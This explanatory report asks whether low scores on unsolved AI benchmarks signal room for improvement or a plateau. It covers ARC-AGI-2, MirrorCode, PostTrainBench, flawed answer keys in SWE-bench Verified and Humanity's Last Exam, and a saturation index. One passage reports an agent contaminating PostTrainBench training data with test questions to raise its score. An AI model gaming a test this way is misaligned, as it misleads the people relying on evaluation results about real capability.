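# Do unsolved benchmarks show that AI systems still have room to improve?

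## What a benchmark measures and how an unsolved one is read

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. The tasks may be exam questions, visual puzzles, software projects or open problems in mathematics. Companies usually publish a new model's scores on a range of benchmarks, and independent organisations run their own tests. Frontier models, the most capable general AI models at a given date, have reached top scores on many benchmarks within months. They still score low on others, which researchers call unsolved.

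Some people conclude from a low benchmark score that AI systems can still improve a lot, while others conclude that the present method of building them is near its limit. Both conclusions appear in forecasts about AI, sometimes based on the same score, and judging between them requires some knowledge of where the score comes from.

### From prompt to score

MirrorCode is a programming benchmark that Epoch AI, which researches trends in AI, developed with METR, a nonprofit that tests what AI systems can do. In every task, the system has to rebuild an existing program without seeing its source code. Tom Adamczewski, the engineer who did most of the work on MirrorCode, described the tasks on Epoch's podcast. One is based on CommonMark, a precise specification of Markdown, a simple notation for formatting text. The original program has about 16,000 lines and converts Markdown into HTML, the code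 of web pages.

The prompt gives the model its instructions and the program's documentation. The model also gets a working copy of the original program that it can run but cannot open. If the documentation leaves it unclear what happens to a stray asterisk, the model can run the original on a line containing one, look at the HTML that comes out, and write code that does the same. It repeatedly runs its own code and corrects the mistakes it finds. The new program's output must match the original's character for character, so a page with one tag out of place does not match even if it would look right in a browser. The best systems at the time of the podcast could do this task.

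The language model supplies the programming knowledge and chooses what to try next, but by itself it only produces text. The harness, the software around the model during a test, passes in the instructions, runs the commands the model writes and returns the results. It also has to handle long MirrorCode runs, which contain many times more text than a model can take in at once. The system condenses the earlier record and continues from the shorter version.

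Whoever runs the test also limits the total amount of text the model may produce. MirrorCode's hardest tasks involve programs of around 100,000 lines. With budgets of up to about a billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one), the best systems made substantial progress on these tasks but did not finish them. Adamczewski's best guess, held with little confidence, was that a larger budget would let them finish. If so, the failure reflects the budget as much as the model's ability.

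It can be hard to divide the credit for a score between harness and model. An engineer writing for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, used OpenAI's GPT-4o on the grid puzzles of ARC-AGI, an earlier version of a benchmark described below. The engineer spent much of the time on the prompts and on how to present the puzzles to the model. The engineer said the solution would have been much worse without that work, and would have failed altogether with a clearly weaker model.

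The scoring rule determines what counts as success, and so which ability the score measures. Exact matching suits MirrorCode because a computer can apply it without human judgement. It also lets the model check its progress against the original at any moment, which Adamczewski thought was part of why the systems could keep going for so long. A high score is therefore evidence about software work in which someone has fixed every detail in advance, while many real programming jobs start from a vaguer request.

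MirrorCode has no measured human baseline. Adamczewski guessed that an experienced engineer without AI help would need several weeks to complete the CommonMark task, but called the guess extremely speculative.

### The human baseline

A human baseline is the score that a stated group of people gets on the same tasks under stated conditions. Both the group and the conditions can change the score a lot, as they did for ARC-AGI-2, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2025. Each ARC-AGI-2 task shows a few pairs of coloured grids, in which an unstated rule turns the first grid into the second. The solver has two attempts to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize found that its human testers spent about 2.3 minutes on a task, and it listed the human score as 100% on its leaderboard.

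*ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)* explains that the 100% means at least two of the nine or ten people who tried each task solved it, at least in part. No known person scored 100%. The same analysis uses the benchmark's technical paper to calculate an average human score. On the 120 tasks behind the AI scores on the leaderboard, an average of about 4.8 people solved each task, so the average score is 53% (4.8 ÷ 9) if nine people tried each one, or 48% if ten did. People also cite two higher averages.

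| Human score on ARC-AGI-2 | What the figure stands for |
|---|---|
| 100% | At least two testers solved each task |
| 75% | Average over all the final test grids, apparently dominated by an easier set for training |
| 60% | Average on ARC Prize's website, for an unclear set of tasks |
| 48–53% | Average on the 120 tasks behind the AI scores |

The 407 testers worked in a conference room in San Diego. They received $115 to $150 for turning up and $5 for each solved task, and they had 90 minutes. They could earn more by skipping a hard puzzle and looking for an easier one, so the averages probably understate what the same people could have done with a fixed set of tasks and no time pressure. The 98% that ARC Prize lists for the first ARC-AGI is the score of one person who attempted all 100 private tasks. Crowd workers in an independent study averaged 64% on a public set.

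OpenAI's GPT-5.2 later scored 52.9% on ARC-AGI-2, slightly more than half the leaderboard's human figure and about the same as the average tester's score.

### How developers make the models

The systems in these tests are large language models or have one at their core. Developers begin with pretraining, in which they give the network text, have it predict the next word, and adjust its internal numbers to make the right word more likely next time. According to *Process vs. Product*, this task is practical because training needs trillions of examples with known answers, and any text that people have written can supply them. Predicting the next line of a program or a proof well also requires some understanding of programs and proofs, so training on this narrow task can produce broad abilities.

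Developers then apply reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a program or a person scores the attempts, and training strengthens whatever behaviour scored better. Mathematics problems with known answers and code that a computer can run and test both suit this method.

A finished model can do better still by computing for longer before it answers. It writes out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, and builds its answer on them. Lunt (2025) writes in *My AI Predictions for 2027* that this lets a model drop a bad path partway and try a different approach. Developers train "reasoning models" to work this way, and Communications of the ACM calls the technique inference-time compute. The extra computation costs money on every question. GPT-5.2 needed a very high reasoning setting to reach its 52.9%, at $1.90 per task.

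Increasing one input, such as model size, does not always raise a benchmark score. *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), the technical paper for the benchmark of that name, reports that the winning entry in a 2020 competition on the first ARC-AGI scored 20% by searching for a small program to solve each puzzle. Between then and early 2024, developers scaled up their basic language models more than 10,000-fold, and the best score hovered around 34%. Someone who looked only at model size at that point would have had good reason to think the benchmark was stuck, but the 2024 competition raised the best score to 55.5%.

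### Two readings of one score

ARC-AGI-2 restarted the cycle. In the launch statement, which Willison (2025) reproduced, Greg Kamradt of ARC Prize said that language models without extended reasoning scored 0% and public reasoning systems scored in the single digits.

Two weeks later, on 6 April, Yarrow (2025) took the scores as a sign of a limit in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *On January 1, 2030, there will be no AGI*. Yarrow predicted that artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI with the breadth of human intelligence) would be neither present nor imminent at the start of 2030. The first reason given was that puzzles which people find easy, and which the designers meant as a low bar, had "starkly revealed" the weaknesses of frontier models. In a comment the next day, Yarrow listed scores of 0.0% for seven OpenAI models, from GPT-2 to o3-mini-high, and wrote that a chart of the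 results would be mostly a flat line. Only the newest reasoning models had scored above zero, and all were below 5%.

Ben West answered on 8 April that exponential growth looks like a flat line with a rise at the end. OpenAI's o1 had scored 0.8% at its low setting, and about a year later o3 had scored 4%, a fivefold increase, or a little over two doublings. Moore's law, the historical trend in computer chips, gives one doubling every two years, so the scores had grown about four times as fast. West did not rely heavily on this calculation and called forecasting from so few points "cursed". He was right to be cautious, because the benchmark has 120 tasks, so 0.8% is one task and 4% is about five. West claimed only that such data cannot rule out fast growth. Yarrow replied that eating one sandwich today and two tomorrow is also very fast growth, and that what matters is whether the growth continues.

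Yarrow and West agreed that the scores were very low but disagreed about how to interpret them. Yarrow thought the puzzles measured a general ability to handle new problems, and that failing them therefore showed a weakness in the models themselves. Another participant, calebp, objected that the designers had picked tasks that AI systems fail, so a low score a few weeks after the benchmark's release was weak evidence of anything. Yarrow considered the timing irrelevant, because a system that generalises well should manage a new puzzle whether the system was released before or after the benchmark.

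On 1 May the same writer (Bouchard, 2025), in *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark*, compared o3's 3% with 60% for "typical humans off the street". ARC Prize seems to have described its testers elsewhere as STEM professionals, who would be a less ordinary group, but the gap was too wide for any choice among the human figures to close. Bouchard also noted that the model versions with the most computation had timed out or given no response on most tasks, so a score would have been a poor measure of what they could solve.

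ARC Prize, which made the benchmark, leaned towards a mild form of the limit reading. It argued from the uniformly poor results that all the frontier reasoning systems shared limitations and that AGI still needed new ideas. This claim is about the methods of the day and leaves open how soon someone might have those ideas. Lunt went further and predicted that large language models as a class would plateau because of how they are built.

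ARC-AGI-2 did not stay unsolved for long. After GPT-5.2 scored 52.9%, Google's Gemini Deep Think reached 85%. Yarrow had said in advance that a high score would show incremental progress towards AGI, and that several years of low scores would show slow progress or none. By that standard, the early scores were a poor guide to progress, since a score near zero can come just before a steep rise. Yarrow had also said that no score on this benchmark, even 100%, would show that a system was an AGI, so the result does not refute the wider prediction about 2030. Whether systems can gain the points they still miss on another benchmark depends on what kind of headroom those points represent.

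### Why the reading matters to forecasters

Forecasters have to judge whether a rising trend will continue or slow. METR's best-known trend tracks the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. According to IEEE Spectrum, that length had been doubling about every seven months. Readers of Lunt's post cited this trend against the prediction of a plateau. Lunt still expected a plateau, arguing that the trend so far would look the same even if progress later slowed.

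The practical difference is large. Lunt was answering *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, and the discussion under the post turned to when a "superhuman coder" would arrive. This is a system that does the coding work of AI research as well as the best human, but faster and cheaply enough that many copies can be run. Lunt guessed 2050 but called the number essentially worthless. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, was looking at the same models in the same year and expected such a system within about five years.

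Forecasters have a poor record of predicting when a trend will level off, which is a reason for caution in reading an unsolved benchmark as a sign that AI progress is about to slow. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* collects examples. One series of energy forecasts predicted year after year that additions of solar power were about to level off, but they kept growing. In early 2026, a team from Wharton fitted several curves to METR's data to predict future AI capabilities, and the essay ranks that forecast first among the failures. This record does not prove that a trend will continue. But models have since passed many tests on which low scores once seemed to show a limit, so anyone who makes the same argument from a low score today has to show how the present failures differ from the earlier ones.

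## What headroom means and how the argument runs

Headroom is the room for improvement that a benchmark still offers. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) uses the word for tests of how well a model keeps track of a very long text, some of which still had headroom in May 2026. But Anthropic's model Claude Mythos had just scored 80% on one of them, where earlier models had scored less than 40%.

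People use the word for three different quantities:

- Scale headroom is the distance between the best current score and the highest score the test allows.
- Demonstrated headroom is the part of that distance that some person or system can demonstrably cover.
- Reachable headroom is the part that known methods could cover with foreseeable resources in a stated time.

These names are not standard terms, and this report uses them only to distinguish the quantities. VGEBench, a benchmark on operating unfamiliar household devices without a manual, provides figures for two of them. *Towards Generalizable Visually Grounded Exploration of Household Devices* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini-3-Flash succeeded in 56.38% of 149 trials, while people with the same interface and interaction limits succeeded in 74.50%. Gemini's scale headroom on these trials is therefore 43.6 points. Its demonstrated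 headroom is at least 18.1 points, or 27 trials, and could be more because people may have failed some trials that Gemini managed. Neither score gives the reachable headroom. People touched the right parts of a device more often, which suggests that better vision would help, but this doesn't show how a developer could improve it or how long that would take.

Demonstrated headroom also depends on whose success counts. *H-ARC* (LeGris, Vong and Lake, 2024) tested 1,729 people on 800 puzzles from the first ARC benchmark. For 790 of the puzzles, at least one person found the solution within three attempts, so nearly every point is achievable by someone. Crowd workers' average scores are far lower, so the same puzzles show much less demonstrated headroom if the average is the target.

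Even scale headroom is only an estimate when a program does the marking. *Verify with Caution* (2025) examined automatic graders that judge whether a generated text is factually accurate. On one dataset, GPT-4-turbo was too lenient and underestimated the headroom by 12.3%, while a grader called MiniCheck was too strict and overestimated it by 11.2%, even though the two were equally accurate.

### Four hard cases

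Suppose a program plays 100 games of noughts and crosses against an opponent that never makes a mistake, scoring one point for a win and half a point for a draw. Perfect play by both sides always ends in a draw, so no program can score more than 50 out of 100. A perfect program therefore has 50 points of scale headroom but no demonstrated or reachable headroom. If the organiser gives a full point for a draw instead, the scale headroom falls to zero, although the program plays exactly as before. We can be certain of the limit because a computer can check every possible game, but hardly any AI benchmark is simple enough to check exhaustively.

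Some puzzles are easy for people and hard for models. Epoch AI's staff laid out and labelled the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and gave AI systems the instruction manual. The systems had to name the step in which each part first appears. The best models scored around 40%. Epoch AI has no careful human baseline, but informal trials suggested that people can do the task in well under half an hour. Most of the remaining 60 points therefore look like demonstrated headroom. People's success shows that the manual contains enough information for the task, but it does not show developers how to build a system that can use that information.

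An open mathematical problem has no demonstrated headroom until someone solves it. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, remained unsolved until November 2026. It might have been false, in which case nobody could have earned the point on a test that required a proof. According to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem*, the mathematician Terence Tao said in March that a proof would almost certainly need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. In August, Anthropic reported that its model Claude had failed to solve the problem, though the attempt produced a different new result.

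Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November that he had found with Claude. It is 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of an argument. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the statement and the proof within about a day.

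In August, demonstrated headroom on this problem was zero, yet the proof came three months later. Experts had no better way to estimate what was reachable. In October an OpenAI model had proved a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis. Jonathan Keating, a mathematician at Oxford, said in Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge* (2026) that he had never expected to see even that in his lifetime. Months before Alpöge's announcement, Alessandro Maria Masullo had also shared work on a proof of the full hypothesis, written without AI, with other mathematicians. Mathematicians are still checking the 900-page draft. If it is correct, a person could already have earned the point while the public record still showed that nobody could.

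The last case is an optimisation task, in which a system has to make something as good as possible and there is no single correct answer. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) tests AI agents on part of an AI developer's job. The agent receives a small language model fresh from pretraining, a target test, one high-end graphics processor and ten hours. It has to find training data, write the training code and hand in a better model. The benchmark uses four small models and seven target tests, which include competition mathematics, science questions and creative writing.

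The overall score is a weighted average over the seven tests. Each test's weight is proportional to 1 / (official score − base score), where the official score is that of the finished version released by the model's developer and the base score is that of the model before any further training. The official versions gain 83.5 points over the base models on BFCL, a test of calling software functions correctly, but only 27.5 on the mathematics test AIME, so one point on AIME counts about three times as much as one on BFCL. An agent that matches the official versions on any one test adds 6.2 points to the total.

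*TrainExplorer* (2026) added newer results in November.

| Who trained the small models | Overall score |
|---|---|
| Nobody | 7.5 |
| Nobody, but with worked examples in the prompt | 18.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent in March 2026 | 23.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in the Claude Code harness | 31.7 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in the Codex harness | 36.2 |
| GLM-5.2 in the TrainExplorer harness | 39.0 |
| The developers' own teams | 51.1 |

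The 51.1% figure is a reference point, and agents have already passed it on individual targets. One agent brought Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89% on BFCL, while Google's own version scores 67%. Epoch AI commented on the chart of results that there is "no reason to stop at 51.1%". The seven tests are scored in percentages, so the arithmetic maximum is 100, but nobody knows how close to it a model this small can come. Scale headroom therefore means little here. It is undefined on AlgoTune, where AI systems try to make numerical programs run faster, because the speed-up scale has no maximum.

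The developers' teams scored 12 points higher than TrainExplorer on PostTrainBench. That gap is not demonstrated headroom, because the teams used thousands of hours of processor time and were building general-purpose models. Their score of 51.1 does not show that anyone could do as well in ten hours on one processor.

### The argument from unsolved benchmarks

People who expect further progress because a benchmark is unsolved rarely set out the whole argument. In full, it has four premises and a conclusion:

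1. It is possible to earn the missing points.
2. Some AI system could earn them.
3. Known methods raise the score.
4. Gains on the test reflect wider capability.
5. So AI systems will continue to improve.

The points may be impossible to earn because of the rules, as in noughts and crosses, or because the answer key is wrong. Even where people can earn them, AI systems might not be able to. For example, the test might require information that the system cannot get, or a mathematical proof might rule out any program that does the task. The human results on VGEBench and the furniture puzzle support only the claim that someone can earn the points. A person's success makes it more plausible that AI systems can earn them too, but that claim needs a separate argument.

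Experiments can test whether known methods raise the score, and PostTrainBench provides a clean one. The same model, GLM-5.2, scored 31.7 in one harness and 39.0 in another. The better harness has the model choose training strategies from a library of more than 300 research papers. It then changes one part of the training process at a time, so the model can identify which change helped. In a smaller trial on one of the four base models, the full system scored 37.8. It scored 32.5 without the library step and 34.2 without isolating each change.

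This premise can hold for the next few points and fail for the rest. Rank and colleagues expected agents to reach about 30 fairly easily, because untrained models often know an answer but give it in the wrong format, and simple training corrects that. They thought matching and then passing the official versions would probably take harder techniques, such as reinforcement learning or training on a stronger model's output, and perhaps new ones. TrainExplorer is already past the score they expected to be easy. Under the benchmark's weights, competition mathematics and creative writing account for about 7 of the 12 points between it and the official versions. It already beats them on function calling, 92% to 85%, so further gains there would be little evidence of how hard the remaining points are.

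Test scores stop being evidence of wider capability when a system can raise its score without the skill being tested. Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall score in the original PostTrainBench results, and it also broke the rules most often. An automatic judge found that it had contaminated the training data in 12 of its 84 runs, for instance by copying test questions into it. Rank and colleagues gave such runs the score of the untrained model. Without that check, scores raised by contamination would have counted as progress in AI research.

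A genuine gain may also be limited to its own field. Nobody could have faked the Riemann proof, but Understanding AI raised the possibility that the ability behind it does not extend far beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and coding. The same models might still struggle to plan a wedding. There is some evidence for this kind of gap. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* describes a trial from November 2026 in which six models did real tasks from the organisation's own work. None met its standard for an employee, including Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, which had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's measure of overall ability, fitted across many benchmarks. The trial shows that a model can do poor work despite a top score. It does not show that the work failed to improve as scores rose, which is what the premise is about.

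Even if all four premises are true, the conclusion does not quite follow, because the premises concern what systems could do and the conclusion predicts what will happen. For the prediction to come true, someone also has to want the missing benchmark points enough to pay for them.

### The argument to a plateau

The opposing argument starts from scores that have stopped rising:

1. Scores on the benchmark are flat.
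2. Developers have made a serious effort to raise them.
3. The cause lies in the method by which they build the systems.
4. So progress is ending.

Scores have to be flat across many tests to support a conclusion about AI in general. Epoch AI found that the best score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) had grown almost twice as fast over the previous two years as over the two years before that. Growth sped up in April 2024, around the time that developers turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Later that year, the length of tasks that AI systems can complete, as measured by METR, began growing 40% faster. Flat scores on a single benchmark during this period would be evidence of little beyond performance on that benchmark's tasks.

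It is easy to overestimate how much effort an agent put in. On PostTrainBench, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 Codex typically stopped after two or three of their ten hours, although longer runs tended to score higher. The choice of harness can also hide an ability almost completely. GPT-5.1 Codex Max scored 19.7 in OpenAI's own harness but 7.7 in OpenCode, an open-source harness. The untrained models score 7.5, so someone who saw only the OpenCode result would have concluded that the agent could not do the job.

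The premise about the method is the hardest to establish, because scores can level off for many reasons. When Rank and colleagues varied the time limit, Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours, while GPT-5.1 Codex Max was still improving at ten. Both are large language models given the same task, so neither the task nor a limit shared by all language models can explain why Opus levelled off. To attribute a plateau to the method, we would need to see different models, with good harnesses and enough resources, all level off at about the same point.

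Developers can also change their method. Scaling up basic language models barely raised their scores on the first ARC benchmark, but other approaches later did much better. The low scores were probably due partly to the method, so the argument's premise was true but its conclusion was false. The argument works only if developers also could not find a replacement method in time.

### Level and rate

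Headroom is the distance between the best score and some higher one, whereas a plateau is a lasting slowdown in how fast capabilities improve, whatever level they have reached. A system that has scored 40% for five years has a lot of headroom on the scale and may also be on a plateau. A capability can also be weak but improving quickly. Epoch AI judged in its newsletter that AI systems reason less well about images than about text, and that their visual reasoning was "growing rapidly, but from a lower base".

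Levels and rates both depend on the scale. *General capability*, a forum post, illustrates this with someone's chance of beating a rival on a mathematics test. If that chance rises from 50% to 73% and then to 88%, the gains are 23 and 15 percentage points, which looks like a slowdown. But the logarithm of the odds of winning, ln(p / (1 − p)), rises from 0 to 1 and then to 2, which is steady progress. The post notes that the spacing of ECI scores also depends on assumptions in the statistical model. Epoch AI's finding of faster growth is therefore about the index, and the growth might look different on another scale.

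Airliners are a clear case of headroom and a plateau together. The IPCC's *7.2.2 Aircraft Historical and Future Developments*, part of a report on aviation by the UN's climate panel, says that the cruising speeds of propeller aircraft rose from about 100 to 300 knots in 20 years, and that the first jet airliners flew at about 450 knots at the end of the 1950s. By the late 1990s most jets cruised at about 500 knots, and the IPCC expected no significant increase over the next 50 years. MIT School of Engineering's *Why hasn’t commercial air travel gotten any faster since the 1960s?* gives 525 knots for the Boeing 707, a common jet of the 1960s, and 480 to 510 for the airliners of 2009. The two accounts differ on whether speeds then rose or fell slightly, but both show that the rapid rise had ended.

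Faster flight was possible all along. Concorde carried passengers at just over twice the speed of sound from 1976 to 2003. Mark Drela, the MIT professor who answered the question, said the main obstacle was fuel economy. Flying faster burns more fuel per passenger-mile, and newer engines with large front fans work best at somewhat lower speeds. A slower aircraft can also have a smaller, lighter and cheaper wing. Supersonic aircraft also caused sonic booms, which led many countries to ban supersonic flights over land.

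Concorde showed that airliners had a great deal of headroom in speed. Whether that headroom was reachable depends on which resources count as foreseeable, because engineers knew how to build more aircraft like it, but there was no mass market that would pay for the fuel. Anyone who predicted faster airliners because faster flight was possible would therefore have been wrong. A benchmark score could level off in the same way if the remaining points cost more than they were worth to developers.

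Aircraft kept improving in other ways while their speeds stayed flat, so it would also have been wrong to infer from the speeds that progress had stopped. The IPCC estimated that fuel efficiency improved by 1–2% a year, or about 70% between 1950 and 1997. The range of long-distance airliners also grew over the jet age, from about 5,000 nautical miles to more than 8,000.

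## Missing points that better systems could not earn

Scale headroom counts every missing point on a test, including points that better AI systems could not earn. Some answer keys are wrong, some tasks leave out information that the solver needs, and some automatic graders mark correct answers as mistakes. A test's practical maximum is the score a perfect system could expect despite these flaws, and it can be well below 100%.

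Suppose a test has 500 items, and no system can earn credit for 30 of them because they are faulty. The highest achievable score is then 470, or 94%. A model that scores 90% has missed 50 items but can gain at most 20 of them, or 4 points rather than 10.

Chance can raise the practical maximum above the share of questions that are valid. If a multiple-choice question has two equally good answers and the key lists only one, a system that picks between them at random earns the point half the time. *Healthy LLMs?* (2025) uses this reasoning to estimate the practical maximum of its benchmark on UK government health information. The team reviewed a random sample of 800 questions, about a tenth of the benchmark, and judged about 5.5% of them ambiguous or invalid. Most of these had two defensible answers, so the team expected a top score of about 97%. In general, if a share *f* of the items is faulty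 and a perfect system still earns a share *g* of the points on those items, the practical maximum is 1 − *f*(1 − *g*).

Points earned by luck on faulty items also make the room for improvement look smaller than it is. If 15 of the 450 items that the model in the first example passed were faulty, it passed only 435 of the 470 sound items and could still gain the other 35, or 7 percentage points. To calculate the real room for improvement, we need to know which items the model passed as well as how many are faulty.

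### Correct code that fails the tests

SWE-bench Verified is a programming benchmark of 500 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a description of a problem, usually a bug, and changes the project's code to fix it. Tests that the model cannot see then check that the problem is gone and the rest of the program still works. OpenAI created this version in 2024 to try to remove faulty tasks from the original SWE-bench. Software engineers reviewed 1,699 of the original tasks, with three engineers on each, and OpenAI kept 500.

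The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in the six months to February 2026. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit to find out whether the models or the tasks were causing the slow progress. The company selected 138 tasks that its model o3 had not consistently solved in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team checked any fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

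In 49 tasks, the tests required the solution to be written in a particular way. One task is to make a diagram tool read Python's type hints, and its tests require a function called `get_annotation`. The description never mentions that name, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. In another 26 tasks, the tests checked for features the description left out. For example, one description covers a single bug in a mathematical function, but the tests come from a change that fixed three. The other seven tasks had various faults.

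The 59.4% covers only tasks that OpenAI chose because a strong model often failed them, so it is not an error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 faulty tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If no system could pass them, the highest possible score would be 83.6%, less than three points above the best score at the time.

However, GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one task require an `edit_only` parameter, which the description does not clearly specify. The model's chain of thought shows that it remembered the parameter from the software's release notes. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce parts of the original fixes or task descriptions, which shows that their training data included some of this material.

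A model that scored 80.9% with 31 such tasks among its passes would have about 45 sound tasks left to solve, worth 9 points. Because faulty tests understate models' ability and memorised solutions overstate it, the score is poor evidence of how much models can still improve. OpenAI has stopped reporting it, and Epoch AI now labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page.

### Wrong answers in Humanity's Last Exam

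Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) consists of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects, written by nearly 1,000 specialists. Contributors could submit a question only if leading AI models failed it. This rule keeps out easy questions but tends to let in questions with wrong answer keys, because a model that answers one correctly appears to fail. In *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), the Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium report more than 70,000 attempts to submit a question, of which about 13,000 passed this check. If 3% of the attempts had a wrong key and all of those passed, they would make up about 16% of the 13,000.

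People then reviewed the questions, but the instructions in *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), an earlier paper on the benchmark, allowed about three to five minutes for each. Reviewers did not have to check an answer if solving the question would take more than five minutes.

The developers later checked the answers more closely. They recruited students from leading US universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full, corrected the kinds of fault they found, and repeated the exercise with 200 more. They estimated the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. If every disputed question were faulty and no system could earn a point on it, the highest achievable score would be about 85%.

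FutureHouse, a research organisation, had estimated that about 30% of the chemistry and biology answers were probably wrong. The Center for AI Safety and its co-authors replied that a review by several experts found disagreement on about 18% of questions in biology, chemistry and health. The figure rises to 25% if one dissenting expert is enough to reject a question. Much of the dispute is about how many experts must object and whether the question's author can respond, since the author may know of an old paper or a laboratory result that the reviewers missed.

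In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed all 2,500 questions. Outside specialists checked each question and answer, several AI models tried to solve it, and a second group of experts made the final decision. They accepted 668 questions without changes, revised 1,143 and left 689 as uncertain. Some later work, including *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), uses a set called HLE-Gold, credited to Zhai and colleagues. Their "gold" set contains only the 668 questions that needed no correction, though the name suggests a corrected exam.

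After the revision, GPT-5.2's score on the text-only questions rose from 33.4% to 43.3%. On the questions whose wording or answer had changed, it rose from 14.4% to 52.5%. The ratio of the two gains suggests that these questions make up about 26% of the text-only set. Many of the other revisions changed only the worked explanation, which does not affect the score. The repair teams could also see answers proposed by AI models. Experts made the final choice, but if they tended to accept models' answers, the revised exam would be easier for models, so part of the gain may not be real.

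Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, had physicists review 98 physics questions from HLE on which every attempt by GPT-5.6 Sol had been marked wrong. The question or its official answer was at fault in 86 cases, the grader was at fault in four, and the model had made a real mistake in only eight.

The same team audited five other physics benchmarks. Two of them, like HLE, consist of new questions written by experts. In the table, the number of correct answers is the score multiplied by the number of questions.

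| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6 Sol's score before and after | Correct answers before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLE (physics) | 202, 116 | 47.3%, 78.7% | 95.5, 91.2 |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0%, 87.2% | 30.5, 42.7 |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3%, 87.5% | 22.6, 47.3 |

The score on the HLE questions rose by 31 points only because the 86 faulty questions were removed, and the number of correct answers fell slightly. The auditors looked only at questions the model failed, so any faulty question it passed is still in the set. The corrected score of 78.7% may therefore be somewhat too high.

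CMT-Benchmark, which covers the theory of solids and liquids, provides better evidence. The auditors reviewed all 50 questions regardless of how the model had done, repaired 29 and dropped one. With the same grading method, the model then answered about 12 more questions correctly.

CritPt is harder to interpret because its official answers are not public. The auditors worked out their own answers to 56 of the 70 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 82.6% on those before they repaired any wording. Even if it had failed the other 14, it would have scored 66% overall, twice the published figure. Ansari and colleagues attribute most of the gap to differences in evaluation. Some of it may come from the set-up, since they gave the model tools and took the published score from Artificial Analysis, a separate testing company.

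Graders can also fail to recognize that two algebraic expressions are equal. One question in PHYBench, another of the six benchmarks, asks for the tension in a rope around three balls. The model answered *P*/(3√6), which equals the official answer, √6*P*/18, but the automatic grader compared the written forms and gave it no credit. Grader errors explain 40 of the 56 apparent failures the auditors examined on PHYBench.

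Better systems could still earn some of the missing points. One HLE question asks for the sum of three numbers that describe the symmetries of certain physics diagrams. GPT-5.6 Sol found the right numbers (48, 16 and 128) in all four attempts, but each time it added their reciprocals instead. The question is sound, and the model would have answered correctly if it had followed the wording.

### Where the 42% error rate comes from

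The *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey by Stanford University's institute HAI, reports error rates of up to 42% on widely used benchmarks. The highest rate is for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and comes from *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* by Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), who did not measure the error rate of the whole test.

To find faulty questions, Truong and colleagues calculated how closely the results on each question matched those on the others, using data from 40 to 91 models per benchmark. Models that do well on the rest of a test should usually do better on a sound question too, so a question that strong models tend to fail and weak ones pass may be flawed. Reviewers then examined the 50 most suspicious questions from each of nine benchmarks.

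They found faults in 42 of the 50 GSM8K questions, or 84%. The AI Index seems to have printed the number of faulty questions as a percentage. Its chart also gives 9%, 23% and 31% for other benchmarks. These cannot be shares of 50 questions, because each question counts for two percentage points.

Even the correct figure of 84% applies only to the most suspicious of the 997 questions. For GSM8K as a whole, Truong and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that about 5% of questions are invalid. They also checked the first 100 questions in order and found problems with about 30, but the grader caused about 28 of these. It could mark "$7.00" wrong when the answer key had "7". A better grader would restore those points without changing the questions or the models.

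### Saturation and stagnation

When the leading models have almost the same score, they may be near a test's practical maximum, or they may all be stuck below it. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated if its top models are statistically indistinguishable and close to the highest score that seems achievable in practice. If the top models are indistinguishable but not close to that score, the benchmark has stagnated.

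In slides about the study, Akhtar and Reuel (2026) cite the first ARC-AGI benchmark as an example of stagnation that later ended. A new method can end stagnation, but a saturated test leaves few points for any method to gain.

Their saturation index measures how close together the top models are. It takes four steps:

1. Take the scores of the best and fifth-best models, *s*₁ and *s*₅, as fractions of full marks.
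2. Replace the number of test items, *n*, with an effective size of √*n*.
3. Calculate the standard error of the gap, which is the typical size of a difference due to chance: SE = √[(*s*₁(1 − *s*₁) + *s*₅(1 − *s*₅)) / √*n*].
4. Divide the gap by this error to get *R* = (*s*₁ − *s*₅) / SE, and calculate *S* = exp(−*R*²).

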